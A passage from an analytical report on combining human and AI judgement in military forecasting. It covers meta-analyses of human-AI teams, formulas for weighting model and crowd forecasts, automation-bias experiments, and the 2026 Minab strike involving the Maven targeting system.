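Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 results also included a score for the AI working alone, and in those the teams still did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments.

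This newer analysis also found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. That fits the earlier proposal, but other differences between the experiments might explain it, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas the 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes. If the AI is usually right, explanations that merely persuade people to follow it would produce the same gain.

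The AI agents may have misread some papers, although an agent built on a rival company's model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors. The analysis's restriction to peer-reviewed papers is a more important limitation for current use, because those papers often test models that are a year or more old.

Forecasting is more like choosing among set options than writing a text, so the less encouraging results are the relevant ones. They suggest that a skilled forecaster would benefit from a mediocre machine, while an average forecaster who can overrule an excellent machine would tend to make its forecasts worse. Since the best AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters on general questions, many analysts may unknowingly be in the second position.

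### Language-model assistants

A forecaster can question a language model, ask it for a base rate or test an argument on it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave language-model assistants to members of the public in November 2023. The 991 participants made six forecasts for the end of that year, including the number of migrants arriving in Europe across the Mediterranean, the dollar's value in roubles and the number of commercial flights.

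One group worked with GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. Another group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a much weaker model that was not supposed to forecast. None of the assistants could search the internet. The researchers measured each person's error in standard deviations of the control group's errors on that question.

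The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the biased one, so the assistants reduced errors by 24 and 28 percent. The biased assistant's surprising success depends partly on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the biased one by 29 percent.

The reason bad advice helped is unclear. When asked directly, the biased assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471 percent, yet the people who used it did slightly better on that question than the control group, so they can't all have copied its answer. Discussing plausible numbers may help people who know little about a subject, or they may have recognised the worst advice and ignored it. In either case, a professional who already knows the rough size of the answer would probably gain less.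 The trial found no consistent evidence that less skilled people benefited more, but its test of skill was short and therefore imprecise.

Schoenegger and colleagues also worried that an assistant would lead everyone to the same number, which would make averaging their forecasts less useful. Their data did not consistently support this either. A warning centre should still watch for converging forecasts, because its analysts might consult the same model about the same crisis, while the study's participants had separate conversations about familiar quantities.

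The trial shows that people can forecast better with a language model that gives numerical forecasts than with a weaker one that doesn't. It did not test whether people using the model were more accurate than the model alone. The far stronger models of late 2026 can surely give an ordinary forecaster more help, but the forecaster also has less to add.

### When a weaker forecast helps

If a person merges two forecasts in their head, the result depends on their skill and their mood. A formula can do it consistently. Suppose a crowd gives an event the probability g and a language model gives it f. The combined forecast is

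h = g + λ(f − g)

where λ sets how far to move from the crowd towards the model. At 0 the model has no influence, and at 1 it replaces the crowd. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when the move reduces the average squared error. Let y be the outcome, 1 or 0. Let M be the average of (f − g)(g − y), which is the disagreement multiplied by the crowd's error, and let A be the average of (f − g)², the squared disagreement. The combined forecast then has an average squared error of

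(error of g) + 2λM + λ²A

This is lowest when λ = −M/A, and the gain over the crowd alone is M²/A. M is negative if the model tends to be higher than the crowd when the crowd is too low, and lower when the crowd is too high. The model's accuracy affects the gain only through M and A, so a model that is less accurate than the crowd can still improve the crowd's forecasts.

For example, suppose the crowd has an average squared error of 0.04 and the model 0.09, and their errors are uncorrelated. M is then −0.04 and A is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The best λ is about 0.31, the gain is 0.04²/0.13 = 0.012, and the combined error is about 0.028. Adding the model reduces the crowd's error by almost a third, even though the model's own error is more than twice the crowd's.

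Now suppose that the model and the crowd make similar mistakes, so that the covariance of their errors is 0.04. Then M is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0, and the gain is also 0. The model's forecasts still differ from the crowd's, but the differences contain no information about where the crowd is wrong. So the size of the difference between an analyst's forecast and a machine's is a poor guide to whether either forecast should change.

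Real gains from combining forecasts of yes-or-no events will be much smaller than in the first example. If an attack has a true probability q, the expected product of the two errors is

q(1 − q) + (g − q)(f − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from chance and is the same for both forecasts, so two perfect forecasters would make the same errors. Only the rest of the error, which comes from misjudging q, can cancel.

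Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 resolved questions. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and simple statistical models. The new ones came from four fairly small language models that saw the question but no news or existing forecast. They estimated separate weights for each source of existing forecasts, using only questions that had already resolved. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25 percent worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts, which scored 0.0757. Adding the four models to the existing forecasts still improved the score by 3.35 percent, to 0.0732 (95 percent interval 1.8 to 4.9 percent).

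The gain was largest where few people had forecast. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the method moved the forecast on average about 20 percent of the way towards the language models' forecasts, compared with only 3 percent in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the gain was close to zero. This pattern is mildly encouraging for military use, because a question about an obscure border may have few informed forecasters.

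Conflict was a small part of the test. On the 72 questions that used ACLED's records of political violence, the language models improved the statistical forecasts from 0.155 to 0.149. The interval for this gain includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. A later test on 1,173 questions from 26 February 2026 onwards was also inconclusive, although the gain was similar to the main one.

In another experiment, Tiwari and colleagues showed the language models the crowd's forecast before asking for theirs. The models' forecasts became more accurate, but the value they added to the crowd's forecast fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Their forecasts had moved closer to the one they were meant to correct. An organisation that compares models only by their individual accuracy would therefore show them the crowd's forecast, and might lose much of the benefit of a separate opinion.

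The same logic suggests that analysts should write down a forecast before they see the machine's, which also seemed to help in the apartment-price experiments. But SAGE provides weak evidence against this, since groups who had seen machine forecasts produced better combined forecasts. The effect may depend on the forecasters' experience. Amateurs with wild estimates could gain more from seeing a sensible number than the group loses by having less independent estimates, while experienced analysts would have more to lose.

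Tiwari and colleagues combined language models with markets, crowds and statistical models, but not with individual analysts. A single analyst makes larger random errors than a crowd, which should leave more for a model to correct. However, an analyst answers few questions, so estimating a reliable λ for that person would take years.

Their language models were also weak by current standards and could not search for news, but a stronger system gave a similar result. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, but that combining the two beat the prices alone. Adding a source does not always help. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) found that the best mixture of a prediction market and an established group of flu models gave the market no weight.

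### Asking another person to break the tie

Estimating λ requires a record of past forecasts, which a new warning team won't have. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less past data. A person and a machine first answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, another person decides. At least one person therefore approves every answer, which may matter where law or policy forbids leaving a decision to a machine.

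If each person is right with probability a, the machine is right with probability b, and all their mistakes are independent, the tree is right with probability

ab + a²(1 − b) + ab(1 − a)

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the machine is wrong and the second person agrees with the first, and where only the first person is wrong and the second agrees with the machine. If each person is right 70 percent of the time and the machine 75 percent, the tree is right 80.5 percent of the time (0.525 + 0.1225 + 0.1575). A majority vote of three such people would be right 78.4 percent of the time. The tree also needs fewer people, an average of 1.4 per question compared with 2.42 for a vote that calls the third person only to break a tie.

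In this example the tree shows complementarity, because it beats both the machine and the people. If people are right 70 percent of the time, the tree beats the machine only until the machine's accuracy reaches about 84.5 percent. Above that, people overrule too many of the machine's correct answers.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets by combining answers that people and machines had already given, so nobody worked in such a team. Two of the datasets concerned world events. The first had 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, answered by 111 people and a time-series model. The tree was right 10.4 percentage points more often than a three-person vote and needed 28 percent fewer human answers. The second had 422 questions from ForecastBench, answered by 500 members of the public and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. On these questions,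 the tree was right 4.5 points more often than the vote.

In all six datasets, however, the tree was less accurate than the machine alone, so an organisation that cared only about accuracy on such questions would have done better to use just the machine. The tree makes more sense for an organisation that requires human approval anyway, or that doubts the machine will stay as accurate as it has been.

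The tree can't catch a mistake that the first person and the machine share, because they agree and nobody calls the second person. This matters greatly for surprise attacks. If their mistakes are independent, as in the example, both are wrong in the same way in 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5 percent of cases. If they tend to make the same mistakes, this could happen in 20 percent of cases. They would then disagree in only 15 percent of cases, and the tree's accuracy would fall to 75.5 percent, hardly better than the machine's 75 percent. The procedure would still appear to be working well, because the first person and the machine would agree in 85 percent of cases instead of 60 percent.

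In October 1973, a model trained on earlier Egyptian exercises would probably have called the build-up at the canal an exercise. An Israeli analyst who remembered the false alarm in May would probably have agreed, and the tree would then have accepted their answer immediately.

A lower cut-off for the machine can narrow this gap. Berger and colleagues treat the machine's forecast as a warning when its probability is above a cut-off, which the user can choose. If the cut-off is 3 percent, another person will examine every case in which the first analyst expects peace and the machine gives more than 3 percent. At a cut-off of zero the machine always warns, so two people must independently expect peace before the team does. Lowering the cut-off creates more work and more false alarms. It also wouldn't help if everyone in the office shared the same theory of the enemy, as most of Israel's analysts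 did.

### Serving analysts and unfamiliar crises

Hardly any of these results come from serving military or intelligence analysts. SAGE's users were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Schoenegger and colleagues recruited participants from a similar website, and Berger and colleagues reused forecasts from both kinds of participants. The two meta-analyses include some experiments with professionals, such as doctors, but most of their experiments are not about forecasting.

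The gap in raw skill may be smaller than it seems. Martin notes that the Good Judgment Project's methods for training people and combining their forecasts produced more accurate forecasts than those of professional analysts with access to classified information. Analysts might also use AI better than these participants did, since Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that online crowd workers tended to gain less from it than other people.

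Secret information could make a larger difference. An analyst who has read an intercepted order has information that a model trained on public data lacks, so their errors should be less alike, and the formula for h predicts a larger gain from combining their forecasts. This is probably the best reason to expect military teams to gain more than the teams in the experiments did. The reason is weaker if the model is given the same intercepts, or if the secret source is part of a deception.

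There is even less evidence about novel events. SAGE's organisers needed questions whose outcomes they could check, often against a regularly published data series, and its models worked best on series with a long history. Benjamin and colleagues pointed out that nobody yet knew whether human judgement could help identify the changes that make statistical forecasts miss. None of the later studies described here tested this directly, and their average scores again come mostly from ordinary questions.

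The weights in a combined forecast can also go out of date, because they are estimated from past cases. In the earlier example, the best λ was 0.31 while the errors of the crowd and the model were uncorrelated. Suppose a new kind of crisis misleads both in the same way, so that the covariance of their errors rises to 0.04 while each remains as accurate as before. The best λ is now zero. A team that keeps using 0.31 would have an average squared error of about 0.045, compared with 0.04 if it ignored the model. An analyst could lower the weight by hand, but only after noticing that the crisis was unlike the cases used to set it.

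## Do human overseers catch the machine's errors?

People catch many of a machine's errors when they can check the answer for themselves, but there is little evidence that they catch errors in forecasts of war. An overseer sees the machine's forecast and decides whether to accept it. This takes less work than contributing a separate forecast that a formula can combine with the machine's, and it keeps a person answerable for the decision.

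### When checking pays

Suppose an overseer corrects a share c of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. If the machine errs in a share e of cases, checking changes accuracy by

c × e − w × (1 − e)

With c at 50 percent and w at 5 percent, the results for every 100 answers are:

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Change in accuracy |
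|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 4.9 | −3.9 points |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 points |
| 50% | 25.0 | 2.5 | +22.5 points |

This overseer reduces accuracy whenever the machine's error rate is below about 9 percent. If the machine is wrong half the time, as it might be on novel inputs, the same overseer greatly improves accuracy.

The formula counts every error equally, but a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a machine always forecasts peace, and five wars begin in 1,000 country-months. The overseer would catch two or three of the wars and raise about 50 false alarms, so accuracy would fall by 4.7 percentage points. Checking would still be worthwhile if a missed war did at least 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems very likely if an alarm leads only to a closer look, but less certain if it leads to mobilisation.

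Catching half of the errors doesn't by itself show skill, because an overseer who flipped a coin would catch as many while overturning half of the correct answers. The example assumes that the overseer does as well on novel inputs as on familiar ones. If novel inputs mislead the overseer too, and the share of errors caught falls to 10 percent, the gain at a 50 percent error rate shrinks from 22.5 points to 2.5.

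### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. It tested 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

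After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 seconds for each, or 7 in the harder rounds. Some features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

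People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while learning more shows them its limits. The drop to 16 percent is based on few people, though, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

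Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer could be an improvement. Among people who had done badly in practice, some changes turned a wrong answer right and others turned a right answer wrong. About half of these changes were improvements for people with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Knowing about AI therefore seems to help people choose which advice to follow.

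### Cadets and serving analysts

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3) for the public group.

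The cadets did not catch all the remaining errors, because these percentages appear to include cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the real rounds were equally good, the cadets ended up with the right answer in about 69 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the public in about 34 percent. These estimates are rough, and the true figures may be lower because the real rounds were harder.

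By this estimate, the cadets caught more than half of the AI's errors and the public caught fewer. The public did the task hardly better than chance, so they could not be expected to check the AI's answers. This is discouraging for forecasting, because an analyst checking a forecast of next month's war has nothing like the guide that cadets could compare the aircraft with.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and military decisions may explain the gap, but they didn't assign anyone to receive it. The cadets also answered three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of cases. That would be a serious failure to use good advice, but the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

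The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it had not. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible on ordinary cases, but on a novel input the same habit would lead an officer to trust a system whose test results no longer apply.

The experiment also covered only one kind of automation bias, following bad advice. It could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine raised no alarm, which is the more dangerous error in strategic warning.

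There is much less evidence on working intelligence analysts. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, explains that few military staff are free to take part in controlled tests and that getting permission takes a long time, so studies may produce too little data for statistical significance. Researchers also rarely know what would have happened if an analyst had decided differently. Some analysts told Dstl that working with AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius", so not all of them regard the machine as an authority.

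Accidents show that crews can trust a machine too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths, partly because their automated systems failed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and aircraft. Established practice was to default to the automated settings. The USS Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner is harder to classify. Wood blames the crew's overconfidence in the ship's combat system, but Kahn and colleagues say that the system identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the identification. If Kahn and colleagues are right, more trust in the system would have prevented the shootdown.

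### The Iran war and the strike at Minab

The 2026 war with Iran is the most recent case of people checking AI output under pressure. The AI was used for targeting rather than forecasting, so the case is only indirect evidence about strategic warning. American and Israeli forces using the Maven Smart System struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

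Accounts differ on how much of the target selection AI did. Kane and Chaudhry and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* both report that Claude suggested targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, and does not directly create targets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has confirmed that the command uses AI but says humans make the final decisions to strike.

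On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

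Old data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. A person familiar with the preliminary finding said that Central Command used target coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. An American analyst had noticed the changes to the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

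AI's role is much less certain. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people rather than AI. According to Torpey, Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among several preventable failures. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

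Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished that day, although Central Command's chief had said in May that it was nearing its end.

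Even if Petraeus is right, the human check may have been nearly useless. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. If the officials' account is also right, some of the staff thought the software was doing that kind of checking for them. This would be the kind of automation bias the aircraft experiments could not measure, in which people don't look because no alarm has sounded.

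At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller institutes. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses' concern fits what officials have said about Minab, but the hearing did not investigate the strike.

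Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in deaths doesn't establish that AI caused it, because deaths also depend on the number and type of strikes. But those who claim that Maven, with its human checks, makes strikes safer should have to provide evidence.

### Time and volume

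Checking 1,000 targets in a day for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Kahn and colleagues note that before the Iran war, a US Army unit using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work comparable to that of a cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts had to check 1,000 targets a day, they would have about 14 minutes for each, even if they did nothing else. Central Command may have had many more reviewers, but the staff cuts that make such software attractive also remove people who might notice a mistake.

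In the aircraft experiment, when the adviser was an AI, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and better-hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Some of the extra changes were improvements.

The obvious remedy is a minimum time for each check that nobody may cut short. None of the experiments described here tested such a rule. Routine forecasting would need only about one full-time person to spend an hour on each of 150 monthly country forecasts. In a fast-moving crisis, the rule would delay warnings, and a commander would have to choose which forecasts should get the full time. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and leaders who think that way are unlikely to protect checkers' time.

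### Rare errors and fading skills

Reliable machines can make people worse at checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking a reliable machine less is usually reasonable, since most checks would find no error. But it means that people will probably catch a smaller share of its errors, c, as the machine improves on familiar cases, even if it remains poor on novel ones.

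War forecasters get especially little practice at spotting errors. At the earlier rate of 0.5 percent per country per month, an analyst who covers five peaceful countries would see a war begin about once every three years, so many analysts will change jobs before they see the machine fail to predict one.

Training on known failures could give analysts the experience they lack. A warning centre could show them the signs available in May and October 1973, with a model's forecast for each, and ask which forecast to reject. The closest evidence for training is the gap of about 10 percentage points between the cadets and the public, but West Point teaches much more than practice with failures, and the gap could instead reflect the kind of people who become cadets. Trainees who saw only failures might learn to reject every forecast, so the exercises need to include cases where the machine was right.

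If a machine does most of their work, people may also lose the skill they need to check it. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, lists gradual loss of skill among the well-documented risks that tests of AI models leave out. The aircraft experiments could not measure this loss either, because the cadets finished theirs in a median of 12 minutes.

A drop in people's accuracy could make the hybrid confirmation tree less accurate than the machine alone. In the earlier example, the tree was right 80.5 percent of the time and the machine 75 percent. If the people's accuracy fell from 70 to 60 percent, the tree would be right only 72 percent of the time.

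Analysts might preserve their skill by regularly forecasting without the machine, as long as somebody scores the results. They could forecast a random tenth of their questions unaided. If the machine is better, those forecasts would be less accurate, but the centre could still use the machine's forecasts for the official product. It is unknown how much practice analysts would need, and none of the studies described here measured it.

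### Conformity and shared information

Adding overseers helps only if they think independently. If three people each catch half of the machine's errors and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss 12.5 percent of the errors. If the second and third follow the first, they will miss 50 percent. Military hierarchy makes such deference more likely, since a captain may hesitate to reject a forecast that a colonel has already accepted. Opinio Juris makes the related point that tests of AI models reveal little about how the systems behave in hierarchical, high-pressure settings.

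The best-supported remedy is to have each person record an estimate before seeing the machine's or anyone else's. This seemed to help in the apartment-price experiments. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people assess a machine's output critically and verify it independently.

People who record an estimate before seeing the machine's advice can still be misled by it. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiments can't measure how much the order helped. Recording the estimate also lets a warning centre compare the analyst's first estimate, the machine's forecast, the final decision and the outcome. The centre can then calculate its own c and w for frequent events, such as monthly changes in fighting,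 but surprise attacks will be too rare for this.

Independent estimates are of little use if they all come from the same information. At Minab, more reviewers looking at the same outdated record would probably have approved the same target. Forecasting has a similar problem when the machine chooses and summarises the intelligence reports that the overseer reads. Anything the machine leaves out is then missing from both the forecast and the overseer's check.

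The overseer therefore needs a source that the machine didn't select, such as a new satellite photograph or a call to the analyst who covers that border. Such sources take staff and time to use, and a deceptive opponent will try to corrupt them too, as Egypt did in 1973.

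## How strong are the arguments for keeping human judgement?

People can do three different jobs in military forecasting. They can make the forecast, check a machine's forecast, or decide what to do about it. An argument for keeping people in one of these jobs may not apply to the others. A minister who has to defend a mobilisation in parliament has a good reason to take that decision personally, but no particular reason to estimate the chance of attack personally. The main arguments run as follows:

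| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Job it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | War keeps producing cases unlike the past, and people handle those better than models | People should have a say in forecasts of new wars | Forecasting, checking |
| Cheap prediction | A decision needs a prediction and a view of what is at stake, and machines make only the prediction cheaper | Good data and human judgement about goals become more valuable | Deciding |
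| Private information | Better information makes better forecasts, and people know things that models don't | People should add what they know | Forecasting, checking |
| Different errors | People and machines go wrong for different reasons, so each can correct the other | Both should contribute | Forecasting, checking |
| Accountability | Somebody must answer for a decision to use force, and a machine can't | A person must take that decision | Deciding |

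### Novelty and the human record

People have a good record on ordinary questions. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Their probabilities were well calibrated, though they tended to be too cautious. They did better on easy forecasts than on hard ones.

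The Good Judgment Project found that amateurs can forecast well too. Thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts for it between 2011 and 2015, the psychologist Barbara Mellers said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forecasting and Anticipatory Thinking* (2018). People can also learn to forecast better. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a think-tank review of more than 100 books and articles, cites a study in which untrained people were 36 percent more accurate than random guessing and people with an hour's training were 41 percent more accurate.

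But a tournament can only score questions that somebody thought to ask in advance. Few regional experts expected Egyptians and Tunisians to bring down their governments in the Arab Spring, so hardly anyone would have written a question about it. The human record in tournaments therefore almost inevitably leaves out the most surprising events.

History provides a less flattering record. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper mainly about new technology, also look back at military surprises such as Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They give four common causes of surprise. The last column below is a judgement about each, since nobody has run the comparison:

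| Cause of the surprise | Example | Would a machine have done better? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker hid its intentions | Russia made its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine look like exercises | Probably not, if it had learned from earlier exercises |
| Observers assumed the event wouldn't happen | In 1968, US analysts saw a Communist build-up in Vietnam but didn't expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday | Only if its training data didn't support the same assumption |
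| Leaders were busy with other problems | Many people had warned of a pandemic before COVID-19 | It could have kept watching, but leaders could have ignored it too |
| Organisations didn't share what they knew | Legal and cultural barriers separated US agencies before 11 September 2001 | Only with access to the files of both sides |

People, like models, can rely too heavily on past cases. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had used such weapons, practised deception and repeatedly obstructed inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no such programme. Experienced analysts had not noticed that the old signs no longer indicated one.

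These failures are strong evidence that people are not good at foreseeing surprises, but much weaker evidence that they are no better at it than machines. Suppose people foresee 20 percent of surprise attacks and models foresee 5 percent. People would miss four attacks out of five, so the historical record would contain many failures, but an armed force that removed its analysts would lose three-quarters of its warnings. A list of past surprises is just as compatible with models being the better forecasters.

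The list also leaves out successes. Russia's disguise in 2022 did not fool Washington, and fp21 counts the US government's anticipation of that invasion as a success. It faults the same government for failing to foresee, only months earlier, how quickly the Afghan state would collapse. Nobody can calculate a human hit rate without a list of all the warnings and all the attacks.

The best reason to expect people to do better is that they can ask why a pattern held. At the same workshop, the psychologist Gary Klein described an American intelligence analyst who noticed that the conditions keeping East and West Germany apart had changed, and who told superiors that Germany could reunify. The published version had so many caveats that it differed greatly from the original thesis, and reunification a few years later came as a surprise. Klein also pointed out that an algorithm that follows historical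 trends needs resetting when the situation changes. A statistical model trained on data from decades of a divided Germany would have provided no basis for predicting reunification.

People can also draw analogies from different kinds of cases. fp21 cites research in which forecasters who worked through analogies in a structured way were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those who didn't. Those who thought of several analogies, or of ones from their own direct experience, were right 60 percent of the time. But participants avoided the technique when left to themselves, because it was hard work.

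Language models have weakened this argument. They can reason about why a pattern held, as Claude and Gemini did when they argued that the 2025 strikes had changed Iran's calculations, and they can draw analogies without fatigue. Klein's contrast therefore applies better to statistical models, which can't use a new kind of sign if their tables have no column for it. People very probably have an advantage over those models at the start of an unusual war. No study has scored people and the best current language models on the same unprecedented events, so neither has been shown to be better at handling novelty.

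Some writers defend human judgement by pointing out that war is unpredictable. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare war with the weather, which follows well-understood physical laws but can be reliably predicted only a week or so ahead. They sensibly advise commanders to be more sceptical of software that predicts human behaviour. They also argue that humans must still exercise judgement because some uncertainty can never be removed, such as uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin. That is a reason to have someone decide how to act when nobody can know what will happen, but not to prefer a human forecaster, because people can't predict the next toss either.

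### What cheaper prediction leaves for people

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use economics to argue that machines will make people more important. They divide decision-making into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether an attack is coming, and judgement determines how much each possible result matters. Cheaper prediction should increase demand for its complements, the things people need in order to use it, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they identify these complements as quality data and clear judgement, and warn that both may be lacking in war.

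Mobilising is worthwhile when the chance of attack is greater than the harm mobilising does divided by the harm it would avert. The forecaster supplies the chance, while the size of each harm depends on what the government values. If the harm averted is 20 times the harm done, the government should mobilise at any probability above 5 percent. Another government might fear that mobilising would provoke its neighbour, and so judge the harm done to be six times greater. Its threshold would be 30 percent. Given the same forecast of 10 percent, the first government should mobilise and the second should wait, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster couldn't show that either was wrong.

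The best objection is that a government can make this judgement in advance, for example by setting a threshold of 30 percent and letting software issue the order. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that automation is possible if somebody can define precisely when to act, and that it would let one judgement at the top cover many cases. But they reply that war rarely allows such precision. The harm done by mobilising might double overnight because peace talks have begun or an ally has withdrawn its support, and a threshold set last year wouldn't reflect that.

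A newer objection is that machines now supply more than predictions. The 2020 essay describes AI as a technology for filling in missing information, but the language models of 2026 can also draft courses of action and produce arguments about goals. Some of their advice on what is at stake may be better than a tired minister's. But a country still needs somebody with the authority to choose between the risk of invasion and the risk of provocation, so this argument for human judgement depends on accountability.

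The economic argument also gives little reason to keep people in forecasting. Goldfarb and Lindsay say people have the "comparative advantage" where data are sparse and goals are disputed, as in strategy and command. Sparse data make a machine's predictions worse, but they can make human predictions worse too. In economics, someone can have a comparative advantage in a job while being worse than a colleague at every job. The colleague can't do everything, so they get more done by dividing the work. A forecasting model can answer every question at once, so this reason for dividing the work is much weaker. People should forecast in these cases only if they improve accuracy, which the economic argument doesn't show.

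Goldfarb and Lindsay's analysis of opponents is more useful to a forecaster. They expect an opponent to change the problem if AI gets good at solving it, so that "the enemy will go beyond the training set". This supports the premise that war keeps producing unfamiliar cases, because an opponent has a reason to create them. But Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect opponents to attack human judgement itself through disinformation and subversion. For example, an enemy who knows that one minister must approve every mobilisation has a good reason to try to deceive or subvert that minister.

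### Information that models lack

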